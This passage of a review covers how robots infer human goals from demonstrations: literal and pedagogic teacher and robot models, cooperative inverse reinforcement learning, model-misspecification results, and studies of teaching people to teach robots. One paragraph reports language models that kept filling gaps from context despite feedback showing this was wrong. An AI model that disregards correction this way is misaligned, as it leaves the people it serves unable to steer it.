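The pedagogic robot's answer is exactly 0 only if the teacher always takes the clearer route. With α = 1, a teacher still takes the pavement one time in four when grass is allowed, and the robot's answer is 1/5. In general the answer is 1 / (3^α + 2), which gives 1/11 for α = 2 and approaches 0 as α grows.

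A literal robot can reach the same conclusion, but it needs to watch more demonstrations. If a literal teacher chooses independently each time, every further walk on the pavement halves the odds that the grass is allowed. The probability falls to 1/5 after two walks, 1/9 after three, and below 5 percent only after five.

This difference in confidence can change what the robot does. With a prior of 1/2, both robots end up thinking the grass is probably forbidden. But suppose the robot starts out 80 percent sure that the grass is allowed, perhaps because it is in most gardens. One walk on the pavement lowers the literal robot's estimate only to 2/3, so it still thinks the grass is probably allowed, while the pedagogic robot's estimate still falls to 0.

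Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, derive a general limit of this kind. Suppose that the true task has k equally good first actions, and that a rival task has m, including all of those k. If a literal robot gives the true task a probability of b and then sees one of the k actions, its new probability is at most

m × b / (m × b + k × (1 − b)),

however perfectly the teacher acts. For forbidden grass, k is 1 and m is 2, so a starting probability of 0.2 can rise only to 1/3. In their own example, a person and a robot take turns to place blocks, and the person wants one of two shapes. If the literal robot begins more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, it completes that shape whichever useful block the person places next. A pedagogic robot lets the person correct it in a single move, whatever it believed at the start.

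### Do people act differently when they teach?

The pedagogic robot is useful only if people change their behaviour when they teach. Ho and colleagues tested this in two online experiments, recruiting 60 people for each. In the first, participants moved across a grid to one of three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, while the others earned one based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves.

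Reaching a goal already shows where it is, so demonstrators had little need to choose their route carefully. They still took the route that better distinguished their goal from the others in an average of 1.82 rounds out of three, compared with 1.05 for people who were only doing the task. They also swerved more often on the way to one of the goals. The model had not predicted this swerving, which Ho and colleagues suggest was a way to signal a direct approach.

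A short proof shows why one route can be clearer than another when both end at the same goal. Suppose there are two goals, X and Y, and two routes to X. Somebody aiming for X takes the outer route with probability a and the inner route with probability b. Somebody aiming for Y, who occasionally makes mistakes, takes those same routes with probabilities d and c. The inner route is the easier one to take by mistake, so c is greater than d, while a is at least as great as b. Then ac > bd, and adding ab to both sides and rearranging gives

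a / (a + d) > b / (b + c).

The left side is a literal observer's belief in X after seeing the outer route, and the right side is that observer's belief after seeing the inner route.

The second experiment was about rules that a learner could apply elsewhere. Participants crossed a grid to a yellow tile that ended the round and earned them points. White tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and cyan tiles were each either safe or dangerous, which made eight possible rules. Participants lost two points for stepping on a dangerous tile. Everyone first practised all eight rules. The researchers then told participants which colours were safe and split them into two groups. One group played only for points. The other was also told that another person would watch their moves and apply the lesson to a different grid, and that this person's points would count towards their own bonus. The researchers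 analysed 58 participants, 29 in each group.

| Average | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy, higher means more varied) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of moves on coloured tiles, after reaching the first one | 82% | 87% |
| Returns to a place already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

People who were only playing took efficient routes, while people who were demonstrating wandered through several safe colours, stayed on them when white tiles were available, and went back and forth where two safe colours met. The formula for a pedagogic teacher fitted the demonstrators' moves better than the literal formula did, even when the researchers let the literal teacher be more random, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the detours. The two groups won about the same number of points, but detours over safe tiles carried no penalty in this game, whereas in a kitchen they would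 take time.

Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of moves to a standard inverse reinforcement learning program, which infers what someone is trying to achieve from how they act. The program treated all the moves as those of people simply doing the task, yet it recovered the true rules better from people who were showing how to do it. So a robot can benefit from a person's deliberate teaching even if its program doesn't account for it.

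In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) tested how much a learner gains from knowing that a demonstration is meant to communicate. They presented 464 of these demonstrations to new participants and asked which colours were safe. The odds of a right answer were about 1.5 times as high when the demonstrator had been trying to show which colours were safe. Telling the observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate raised the odds by a factor of only 1.14. In a second task, certain tiles were either likely or unlikely to make a player jump two squares. Of the 80 players, 41 had to show a partner which it was, and the other 39 just played. Showing more than doubled the odds of a right answer among 320 observers, but telling observers that the player was trying to communicate made no detectable difference.

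In these experiments, most of the benefit came from what the teacher did, and little from how the learner interpreted it. The researchers point out that the jumping task had only two possible answers, so interpretation could add little. Interpretation might add more in a chore with hundreds of hypotheses, but neither experiment shows that.

### A game in which only the human knows the goal

The people in these experiments taught because the researchers paid them to. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a situation in which teaching itself benefits the teacher. They model a human and a robot as two players in a game who always receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it.

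The game has a set S of states of the world and a set of actions for each player, Aᴴ and Aᴿ. T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions. Θ is the set of things the human might want, and θ is the one the human actually wants. Both players receive the reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), and both know the starting probabilities P₀ over states and wants. A discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The rules don't require the human to teach or the robot to learn, but both benefit when this happens because a robot that understands the goal earns more reward for both of them.

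Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the human acts as an expert would if no robot were there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting this way is not always the best way to teach. In their example, the human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

Suppose that θ is 0.49, so the human likes staples very slightly more. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so an expert makes two staples. The robot infers a clear preference and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human had made one of each, the robot would have made 50 of each, worth 50. The human would have given up 0.02 and gained 4.1. More generally, two staples lead to a total of 92 × (1 − θ) and one of each leads to 51, so for a human who likes staples more, one of each is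 better whenever θ is above 41/92, or about 0.45. By symmetry, the upper limit is 51/92, or about 0.55, whereas an expert would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

The theorem proves only that such games exist, so an expert demonstration can still be a good lesson in other games. The result also does not depend on the robot being pedagogic. The robot in the example assumes the human is an expert, and the human does better by taking advantage of that assumption.

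Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a human steering a robot around a map with good and bad areas. An expert drove straight to the best place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. A human who chose moves to teach the robot visited two good areas. Over 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, the robot did better after being taught this way. It also did better if it expected the human to be good but not perfect. If it expected perfection, many different preferences would have led to the same route, so the robot could not tell from the route which preferences the human had.

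### A simulated cook

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, solved a version of this game in which the human makes mistakes and the robot expects to be taught. If b is the robot's current belief about what the human wants, the human chooses action a with probability

P(a | θ, b) ∝ exp(β × Q(a, b; θ)),

and the robot uses that same probability as the likelihood when it updates b. Q is the best result the pair can expect after that action. It depends on b, so an action can be worth taking because of what the robot will conclude from it. Larger values of β mean a more careful human. There is a circle here, because Q depends on how the robot will interpret the action, and the right interpretation depends on Q. The researchers solve it by working backwards from the end of the task.

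In one example, a human wants soup but the robot thinks she wants salad. She acts the same way whether the robot is literal or pedagogic, and at one point she waits a turn when she could have added spinach. A literal robot learns nothing useful from the wait, and the meal fails. A pedagogic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it helps make soup.

With four possible recipes, the pairs made the right one this often:

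| Simulated human | Expert human, literal robot | Pedagogic human, pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Very erratic (β = 1) | 24% | 29% |
| Less erratic (β = 2.5) | 38% | 70% |
| Fairly careful (β = 5) | 46% | 97% |
| Never makes mistakes | 71% | 100% |

These are large gains, but both players change from one column to the other, so the table cannot show how much of the gain is due to the robot's interpretation. Fisac and colleagues also tested only simulated humans, which in the right-hand column followed the same formula that the robot used to interpret them. The researchers rely on earlier psychological research for the claim that people teach this way.

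A year later, some of the same researchers asked 12 people to cook with two virtual robots, one literal and one pedagogic (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018, *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). The pedagogic robot did slightly better overall, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.08). It was clearly better only with five possible recipes, where each participant had one attempt per robot. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the pedagogic robot. Many said they had behaved much the same with both robots, and one described choosing ingredients to rule out wrong recipes as fast as possible.

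This suggests that people may teach without special effort. But ten of the 12 participants had a technical background, and the researchers had told them all which robot expected to be taught and which would only observe. Malik and colleagues call the study very preliminary.

Calculating the best strategy was another obstacle, which researchers have greatly reduced. The standard exact method ran out of memory with four recipes, while the method of Malik and colleagues took less than half a second with six. *AssistanceZero* (2025) applies the same kind of game, now usually called an assistance game, to a building task similar to *Minecraft* with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify a class of games in which the fourth step of the ladder, the pedagogic robot, is already the best possible partner, so no further calculation is needed.

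### What the teacher has to know

The formula for a pedagogic teacher contains R₀, the robot's own way of learning, which a naive user by definition does not know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect "experienced users", a different group, to give demonstrations designed for fast learning. The argument covers first-time owners only if people's habits of teaching other people also suit a robot.

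A pedagogic teacher also has to know which wrong ideas the learner might have. In the coloured-tile experiment, everyone had just practised all eight possible rules, so they knew what their partner needed to rule out. The owner clearing the table has no such list. It may never occur to them that "everything except flowers" is one of the robot's candidate rules, in which case they will not think to carry a vase away to correct it.

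The teacher also has to keep track of what the learner has already understood. In an earlier version of their model (*Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*), Ho, Littman and colleagues assume that the teacher knows this with certainty, but they admit that this is rarely true. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, simulated teaching with and without this certainty. Their teachers show a learner two ways of doing a task and say which is better. A learner that picks its own pairs can expect to rule out at most about half of the remaining possibilities with each answer, while a teacher who knows the right answer can pick a pair that rules out three quarters. When the teacher knew exactly what the learner believed, the learner needed about half as many rounds as when it chose the pairs itself. Four teachers who took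 turns without seeing each other's lessons, as family members might, lost part of that advantage because they taught things the learner already knew.

Finally, the person and the robot have to give an action the same meaning. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person pressing a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Pressing blue for blue is the obvious convention, but pressing blue for red would work equally well if both sides expected it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating the best strategies for players who can agree on everything beforehand, and write that programming both players in this way is "clearly infeasible in reality". An owner who holds up a clean bowl and shakes their head has made no such agreement with the robot, which might take the gesture to mean "leave this one", "leave all bowls" or "this should have been in the cupboard".

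## The view that the robot should take its teacher literally

A pedagogic robot learns more from a demonstration by assuming that the teacher chose the demonstration in order to be understood. Milli and Dragan point out that a robot's maker cannot know whether an owner will do this. One owner may act out a lesson, while another may just clear the table as the robot watches. Any fixed assumption about teachers will be wrong for some of them, so Milli and Dragan ask which mistake does less harm, and conclude that assuming a literal teacher is safer.

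### A pedagogic robot with a literal teacher

In the garden example, a literal teacher takes the pavement half the time even where the grass is allowed, but the pedagogic robot rules the grass out whenever it sees the teacher take the pavement. If the grass is allowed in 100 of 200 gardens, the robot will be certain, wrongly, that it is forbidden in 50 of those 100.

The opposite mismatch, a literal robot with a pedagogic teacher, is milder. A pedagogic teacher takes the pavement only when the grass is forbidden, but a literal robot that sees this still gives a probability of 1/3 that the grass is allowed. It is too cautious, and further walks will correct it. A pedagogic robot that makes no allowance for slips can't be corrected this way. If someone takes the pavement one day and walks on the grass the next, both rules have a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule requires the robot to divide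 zero by zero.

This certainty makes the robot's guesses worse only when a literal robot would have guessed differently. This happens if grass is allowed in 160 of the 200 gardens and both robots know it. A literal teacher takes the pavement in 80 of the gardens where grass is allowed and in all 40 where it is forbidden. After seeing the teacher take the pavement, the literal robot still thinks grass is probably allowed, so it is wrong only in the 40 gardens where grass is forbidden. The pedagogic robot guesses "forbidden" and is wrong in the 80 where it is allowed.

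| Teacher | Robot | Right guesses in 200 gardens |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 200 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 160 |
| Literal | Literal | 160 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 120 |

### Proving the ranking

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairs come in this order, ties included, in any game where the teacher and the robot receive the same payoff. Let H₀ be the literal teacher, H₁ the pedagogic teacher, R₀ the literal robot and R₁ the pedagogic robot. U(H, R) is the payoff for a pair, which can be the reward from the task or how often the robot infers the right goal. The claim is

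U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

Each inequality follows from how one of the players is defined:

- U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because the pedagogic robot is the best possible partner for a pedagogic teacher.
- U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because the pedagogic teacher does at least as well with a literal robot as the literal teacher does.
- U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because the literal robot is the best possible partner for a literal teacher.

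The proof allows a pedagogic teacher to be biased or clumsy in any way, as long as their lessons work at least as well on a literal robot as simply doing the task would. It follows that a literal robot with a pedagogic teacher does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal teacher, whatever the task.

But this doesn't settle which robot to build, because the two mismatched pairs have different teachers as well as different robots. A maker chooses only the robot. The first inequality favours the pedagogic robot for owners who teach pedagogically, and the third favours the literal robot for the rest. If a share p of owners are pedagogic, the pedagogic robot does better on average when

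p × [U(H₁, R₁) − U(H₁, R₀)] > (1 − p) × [U(H₀, R₀) − U(H₀, R₁)].

In the 200 gardens, both differences are 40, so the pedagogic robot is the better choice if more than half of owners are pedagogic. In other tasks, that threshold could be almost anywhere.

The proof also assumes that each robot has an exact model of its intended teacher. The second inequality may fail for naive users, since someone who tries to be helpful without knowing how the robot learns could give a worse lesson than someone who just does the chore.

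Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the comparison leaves out how much control the person has. In their block-building example, one well-chosen block can correct a pedagogic robot when nothing would correct a literal one. They argue that this makes a pedagogic robot more responsive to people even if its model of them is inaccurate.

In their example, the pedagogic robot can also misinterpret a literal teacher. Suppose the person wants the shape that either block could begin, and places blocks without thinking about the robot. Half the time they will happen to choose the block the robot treats as a request for the other shape, and it will build the wrong one. Their proof assumes the person always picks the more informative block, however small the benefit, and they ran no tests with people.

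### Real teachers and the two robots

Milli and Dragan gave both robots the human demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected in the coloured-tile game, where one group played for points and the other also tried to show a partner which colours were safe. Each robot started with all eight possible rules equally likely, updated the probabilities after every move, and finally named the most likely rule. The teacher models used the settings that had best matched these same people.

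As the ranking predicts, the pedagogic robot with people who were only playing did worse than the literal robot with people who were teaching. But with people who were teaching, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic one, though the difference could be due to chance. If this result holds generally, the literal robot is at least as good for everyone, so the share of pedagogic owners no longer matters.

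The pedagogic robot did outperform the literal one when the researchers replaced the people with simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic formula exactly. So the problem was that people don't teach exactly as the formula predicts.

Milli and Dragan suspected that some people in the teaching group had simply done the task instead of teaching, so they checked which formula fitted each person better. The literal formula fitted 89.7 percent of those playing for points better, but the pedagogic formula fitted only 70.0 percent of those teaching better. They then simulated a group in which 70 percent of teachers were pedagogic and the rest literal. The pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90 percent, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

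People may also mix the two styles within one demonstration. The model that best fitted the teaching group as a whole gave each move an even chance of being literal or pedagogic. Even a mix of 1 percent of one style and 99 percent of the other fitted far better than either style alone, probably because a pure formula gives almost no probability to a few of the moves people made. The simulated pedagogic robot was right 97 percent of the time when every simulated teacher used an even mix, and 90 percent of the time when each used the mix that best fitted one real person.

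This explains only part of the result. At 90 percent, the simulated pedagogic robot would still beat the literal one, but with real people it did not. Milli and Dragan acknowledge that their hypothesis "does not explain the full story". They think the better reason to choose a literal robot is that it copes when people depart from the formula in ways nobody has identified yet.

That argument rests on one online game with 60 participants, who were teaching another person, not a robot. The game had only eight possible rules, and detours over safe tiles carried no penalty. The result was close among people who were teaching, so it is weak evidence that the literal robot is better for them, but good evidence that the pedagogic robot's advantage in simulation can disappear with real teachers.

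### Predicting people better and understanding them worse

Milli and Dragan gave the pedagogic robot a better model of its teacher, one that mixes both styles. This model predicted people's moves much better, but the robot was no better at inferring the rules. They also use a small example to show that a model that predicts better can even lead to worse inferences.

Suppose there are two tasks, A and B, and three possible demonstrations, x, y and z. The robot's designers have records of nine lessons and two models of how teachers choose.

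| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons recorded for task A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Lessons recorded for task B | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Model 1: probability if the task is A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 1: probability if the task is B | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2: probability if the task is A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 2: probability if the task is B | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Each model's score is the product of the probabilities it gives to the nine demonstrations. Model 1 scores (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, or about 0.0033, and Model 2 scores (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵, or about 0.0008. Model 1's score is four times as high, so it predicts the teachers better.

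To score the inferences, multiply together the probabilities that the robot gives to the right task after each lesson, starting from 1/2 for each task. With either model, x always means A and z always means B, so only the three lessons with y make a difference. Model 1 leaves the robot undecided about y and scores (1/2)³ = 0.125. Model 2 gives B a probability of 2/3 after y, which is helpful for the two lessons about B and unhelpful for the one about A. It scores (1/3) × (2/3)² ≈ 0.148, so it infers the task better. (Milli and Dragan print the last exponent as 3, which would give 0.099 and reverse the result, but only two of the three y lessons were about B.)

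Model 1 matches the recorded frequencies exactly but still loses because the robot gives both tasks the same starting probability, although six of the nine lessons were about B. If the robot started from 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B, Model 1 would also score 0.148. Model 2 is wrong about teachers, but its error happens to cancel the one in the robot's starting probabilities.

A robot that predicts its teacher's behavior better may therefore not be better at inferring what the teacher wants if something else it assumes is wrong, as it nearly always will be in a home. The example does not show that this happened in the tile game, and Milli and Dragan say only that it may help explain the result.

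### How wrong the model of a teacher can be

A literal robot has a model of its teacher too. It usually assumes that the teacher tends to choose good actions and makes random mistakes, but people's mistakes are often systematic. *Human irrationality* (2021) includes a simulation of a short-sighted walker who goes to a nearby reward without noticing another one further away. A robot that assumes the walker is far-sighted concludes that the distant reward can't be worth much more than the near one. In the paper's simulations, wrong assumptions about the human did much more damage than the human's irrationality itself. An owner who always puts the glasses on the nearest bit of worktop, and is annoyed to find them there at breakfast, could teach a literal robot that they belong there.

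In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show that a small error in the robot's model of the human can, in the worst case, lead to a large error about what the human wants. Their result covers tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any set of recorded demonstrations, there is a possible teacher whose behaviour is as close as one likes to the robot's model in every situation, yet the robot's estimate of the goal is wrong by more than half the largest possible error. They construct this teacher by changing the model's probabilities only at the exact actions in the recording, a kind of error they consider unlikely in practice.

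They also prove a more hopeful result. Suppose that making a goal more valuable never makes a person less likely to pursue it. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla when the chocolate gets better. Under a precise version of this condition, called strong log-concavity, the expected error in the inferred goal is at most

(2 / c) × (average difference between the real person's behaviour and the model).

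The constant c measures how strongly the condition holds, and the average is over the situations the person gets into. The condition can fail even in simple navigation tasks, but it held for many of the biases the researchers tried.

They checked the result with ten people playing *Lunar Lander*, a video game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and often crashed before reaching landing pads that were off to one side. The robot had to infer where the pad was, and its estimates steadily improved as the researchers changed its model of the players from a near-perfect pilot towards how they actually flew. The test was easy because the robot only had to infer a single number, the pad's position.

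This result and Milli and Dragan's example can both be true, although they seem to contradict each other (Dragan co-wrote both papers). Hong and colleagues prove only that the upper limit on the error falls as the model improves. The error itself can rise for a while below that limit. Their proof also assumes that enough data would single out one goal.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drop that last assumption and reach a more pessimistic conclusion. Of the three standard models of human behaviour they examine, the one that assumes a person always acts optimally tolerates no misspecification. The other two allow for some randomness and tolerate several kinds. But none tolerates even a slight error about how much the person discounts the future or how the world responds to actions. However small such an error is,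 the inferred goal can be wrong by about 0.5 on a scale where the largest possible error is 1.

Skalse and Abate's proof uses pairs of quite different goals that lead to the same behaviour, a case that Hong and colleagues had set aside. The proof describes the worst case over every possible goal, so it does not show that a robot clearing a table will usually be that far wrong. But watching the person for longer cannot remove the risk, because the proof already assumes unlimited data. Skalse and Abate expect new models of behaviour to have the same weakness, which would include a model of how people teach.

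The most recent result is milder. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a teacher who acts as if pursuing a slightly wrong version of the goal, or who is more or less erratic than the robot assumes. With enough data, what the robot learns works about as well in new settings as the teacher's own behaviour would. Misjudging how erratic the teacher is does no harm in principle, because it only makes the robot think that the person cares more or less strongly about the same things. But the result covers only teachers whose behaviour looks like the sensible pursuit of a similar goal, which may exclude someone who steps back and forth between two tiles to make a point.

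### Why watching cannot settle the question

A robot might avoid all this by learning how people behave and what they want at the same time, though it would need more than people's behaviour to do so, as Armstrong and Mindermann prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They split a person into a reward function R, which describes what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes every bias and limitation. The robot sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

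If the owner leaves a clean bowl on the table every evening, at least three explanations fit perfectly:

- The owner wants exactly what happened and is perfectly rational.
- The owner wants the opposite and reliably does the wrong thing.
- The owner wants nothing, and this is just how they move.

More evenings won't help, because all three explanations predict every evening equally well. The usual response, preferring the simplest explanation, won't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that these absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be, while the true account of a person's wants and weaknesses is probably much more complicated. Even if the robot had the true account, reversing both the wants and the planner would produce another that fits equally well and is about as simple.

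Because people understand one another, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation alone. Robots need such "normative assumptions" too, and someone has to supply them. Two candidates are that the teacher is literal and that the teacher is pedagogic. If an owner carries a glass the long way round the table, a literal robot may conclude that the owner likes that route, and a pedagogic robot that the owner is pointing something out, but nobody can tell from the walk alone which robot is right.

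The theorem applies to a robot that considers every possible planner. If the robot considers only a short list of plausible ways of teaching, the evidence can distinguish between them.

### Learning how each person teaches

Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, use such a list. They object to giving every user the same fixed model. Their robot keeps a probability for each combination of a task θ and a teaching strategy φ, and updates them together:

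b′(θ, φ) ∝ b(θ, φ) × P(action | θ, φ).

Here b is the robot's belief before it sees the person's action, and b′ is its belief afterwards. In one example, a person teaches a robot to sort screws into short and long by pointing at one short screw at a time. Some people point at the longest screw that still counts as short, which is very informative, and others point at any short screw.

In a smaller version, there are six screws, from 1 to 6 cm long, and "short" means either up to 3 cm or up to 6 cm. The robot starts with a probability of 1/4 for each combination. The person points at the 3 cm screw, then at the 2 cm screw in the next round.

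| "Short" means | The person points at | Start | After the 3 cm screw | After the 2 cm screw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 cm | The longest short screw | 1/4 | 6/9 | 0 |
| Up to 3 cm | Any short screw | 1/4 | 2/9 | 4/5 |
| Up to 6 cm | The longest short screw | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Up to 6 cm | Any short screw | 1/4 | 1/9 | 1/5 |

After the first round, the robot is 8/9 sure that "short" means up to 3 cm, mostly because the person may have been using the informative strategy of pointing at the longest short one. The second round rules that strategy out, so the robot reinterprets the first gesture and its confidence falls to 4/5. A robot that always assumed the informative strategy would have been certain after the first round and unable to explain the second.

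Losey and O'Malley ran their full version with 100,000 simulated users. The robot that learned each user's strategy made fewer sorting errors than robots that assumed everyone used the same strategy, and came close to a robot that was given the strategy in advance. It overtook the single-strategy robots even when its starting assumptions were wrong, for example when it treated the strategies as equally common but 90 percent of users preferred the informative one.

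In a second simulation, users labelled each of the 64 squares on a grid with a move, and the robot inferred what they valued. Some users leaned towards good squares on the way to their goal and others towards bad ones. The robot that inferred this leaning lost less reward than robots that assumed either extreme, in all nine conditions tested. It kept its advantage when the researchers mixed random moves into the demonstrations. They did not test a robot that assumed no leaning, which is the ordinary literal assumption, so the simulation doesn't show how much inferring the leaning would gain over taking users literally.

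All the users were simulated, and all except the random movers followed strategies from the robot's own list. Milli and Dragan tried a similar idea with the tile data and report that letting the pedagogic robot estimate how pedagogic each person was made no difference to its accuracy. The results are compatible because simulated teachers differ only in ways the robot's designers thought of. Losey and O'Malley acknowledge that a real user may fit none of the listed strategies, and suggest using data from earlier users to extend the list.

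They also assume that each user's strategy stays the same, although they say the method could allow for change by gradually forgetting old evidence. A naive user's strategy will probably change, since people learn what works. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), nearly all earlier methods that model human mistakes make the same assumption. That paper tries to infer the preferences of people who are still learning.

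In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a model to infer goals directly from behaviour, using examples from tasks where the goal is known. This removes the need for a list of strategies. The behaviour can be clumsy, or a gesture that does nothing to complete the task, as long as it carries some information about the goal. In tests with simulated robot arms, the method inferred goals from very poor demonstrations about as accurately as those demonstrations allowed. Berlin's odds for block-teaching gestures were a simple, hand-counted form of the same idea.

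The method avoids choosing between a literal and a pedagogic teacher, but it works only if the people who use the robot behave like the people in the training data. A maker would have to record many naive users teaching many chores and note what the user wanted each time. If the company recorded its own engineers instead, the robot would learn to interpret how engineers teach, which may differ from how ordinary users do.

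A learner may not change how it interprets people even when it is corrected. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) tested language models with two speakers who gave incomplete instructions. One speaker expected the listener to fill the gaps from context, and the models did so in 89 to 98 percent of cases. The other speaker was literal, and feedback often showed that filling the gaps was a mistake, but Claude still did so in 92.4 percent of cases, GPT in 79 percent and Gemini in 70 percent. Some people also keep their interpretation and only become less confident in it. A home robot that relied on such a model to interpret its owner could therefore fill gaps from context by default and be slow to stop when corrected.

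Milli and Dragan write that simpler robots may be better if that makes them easier to teach, and that researchers could help people become more pedagogic. By their ranking, a literal robot does at least as well with a pedagogic teacher as with a literal one, so the maker doesn't need to guess which kind of owner will buy it. When the grass is allowed in half of the 200 gardens, the literal robot guesses right in 150 of them with a literal teacher and in all 200 with a pedagogic one.

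## The view that the person should be helped to teach better

A literal robot can learn more from a teacher who chooses clear demonstrations. Some researchers therefore keep the robot's learning method the same and try to improve the person's teaching through instructions, practice, or feedback on what the robot has learned so far.

Training people to teach robots is cheap for the maker, who can film one video for all buyers. Feedback also gives naive users some idea of what the robot will learn from their demonstrations, which they lack by definition. But owners have to learn a new skill before the robot is much use to them, and the approach fails if most of them can't learn it well enough.

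### A manual, a tutorial or a video

In *Teaching People How to Teach Robots*, Cakmak and Takayama (2014) left each of 30 people, aged 19 to 70, alone with a two-armed robot called the PR2 and asked them to imagine they had just bought it. Participants taught the robot by moving its arms by hand and speaking commands such as "save pose". The robot then moved through the saved poses in order.

Everyone received a one-page manual listing the commands. Ten people got nothing else. Ten also got a written tutorial with exercises, and ten got a video of about three and a half minutes that showed somebody doing those exercises. Each person then had to teach the robot to move a pill bottle across a table, take it from a shelf, pass it from one hand to the other, and fold a towel. Anyone who got stuck could call the experimenter, as if calling a helpline.

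| | Manual only | Manual and tutorial | Manual and video |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who called for help, out of 10 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Average minutes spent teaching all four skills | 31.0 | 29.6 | 25.0 |
| Average uses of the "undo" command | 1.8 | 1.8 | 4.2 |

For every skill, more people succeeded in the video group than in either of the other groups. The video group also taught the first skill faster than the people who had only the manual, although the differences in total time could be due to chance. Both the video and tutorial groups spent about the same time on their materials, but everyone in the video group watched the whole video, while only two of the ten people with the tutorial finished it. The manual contained the answers to the questions people called about. It listed the undo command last, and the tutorial had people practise it near the end, which few reached.

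The video taught people to operate the robot, which is only part of teaching it. In the survey afterwards, one participant said they had been unsure whether the robot recorded whole movements or only the saved poses, and had guessed from the way its elbow bumped the table. Another used spare time to teach it to hit a toy bear with a plastic bowling pin. The robot could only repeat the poses it had saved, so the pin fell over when it no longer stood in exactly the same place. Cakmak and Takayama themselves suspect that the video's effect was superficial, and attribute much of the learning to trial and error.

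### Showing people which example to give next

Trial and error helps only if people can see what went wrong. In *How Can Everyday Users Efficiently Teach Robots by Demonstrations?*, Sakr, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave 24 novices feedback after every demonstration. The novices used a joystick to make a robot arm draw a path through a maze on a whiteboard. The robot then had to find its own way to the target from anywhere in a starting zone of 45 by 15 centimetres.

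After each demonstration, the software learned from all the examples so far and tried out 56 starting points. It scored the robot's path from each one as

p = w₁ × (distance from the target at the end) + w₂ × (collisions with obstacles) + w₃ × (points outside the maze).

The software scales each of the three quantities by its largest value, and the researchers chose the weights w by experiment. The software then converts the scores into entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and shows the person where entropy is highest. Participants wore an augmented-reality headset, which adds images to the wearer's view of the room. Half saw a coloured map of the whole zone, and the other half saw only the most uncertain point.

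Each person first gave as many demonstrations as they thought the robot needed. After three rounds with guidance, they taught the same maze without it, and then a reversed maze with one starting point and a wide target zone. The researchers measured teaching efficiency as

η = (share of tested points at which the robot succeeds) / (number of demonstrations).

Efficiency is the share of points covered divided by the number of demonstrations, so covering 90 percent of the points scores 0.1 with nine demonstrations and 0.3 with three. After the training, efficiency on the same maze rose by 140 percent for people who had seen the map and by 164 percent for those who had seen single points. On the reversed maze, it rose by 146 and 198 percent, respectively. The median number of demonstrations fell from six or seven to four. Before the training, 19 of the 24 people had spread their examples over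 the zone in a grid, and afterwards they mostly used the corners.

However, the robot succeeded at about the same share of points before and after the training. People had learned to get the same result with less work, which would matter more for a chore that takes ten minutes to demonstrate than for a maze. The experiment also had no group that practised without guidance, so part of the gain may come from practice. Both mazes had a rectangular zone, where choosing the corners works well.

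Eight of the 24 people thought they had done worse after the training. One, who had gone from 16 demonstrations to four, was no longer sure they had covered enough. Choosing good places to demonstrate could not make up for clumsy driving. One person's three smooth demonstrations covered the whole zone, while another's six poor ones covered 43 percent of it.

The guidance also needs a test of success that the software can apply by itself. In the maze, success means reaching the target without hitting anything. For clearing a table, similar software could prompt the owner to demonstrate with a plate at the far end. But it could not check whether the robot was right to leave the clean bowl, because that is what the owner is trying to teach.

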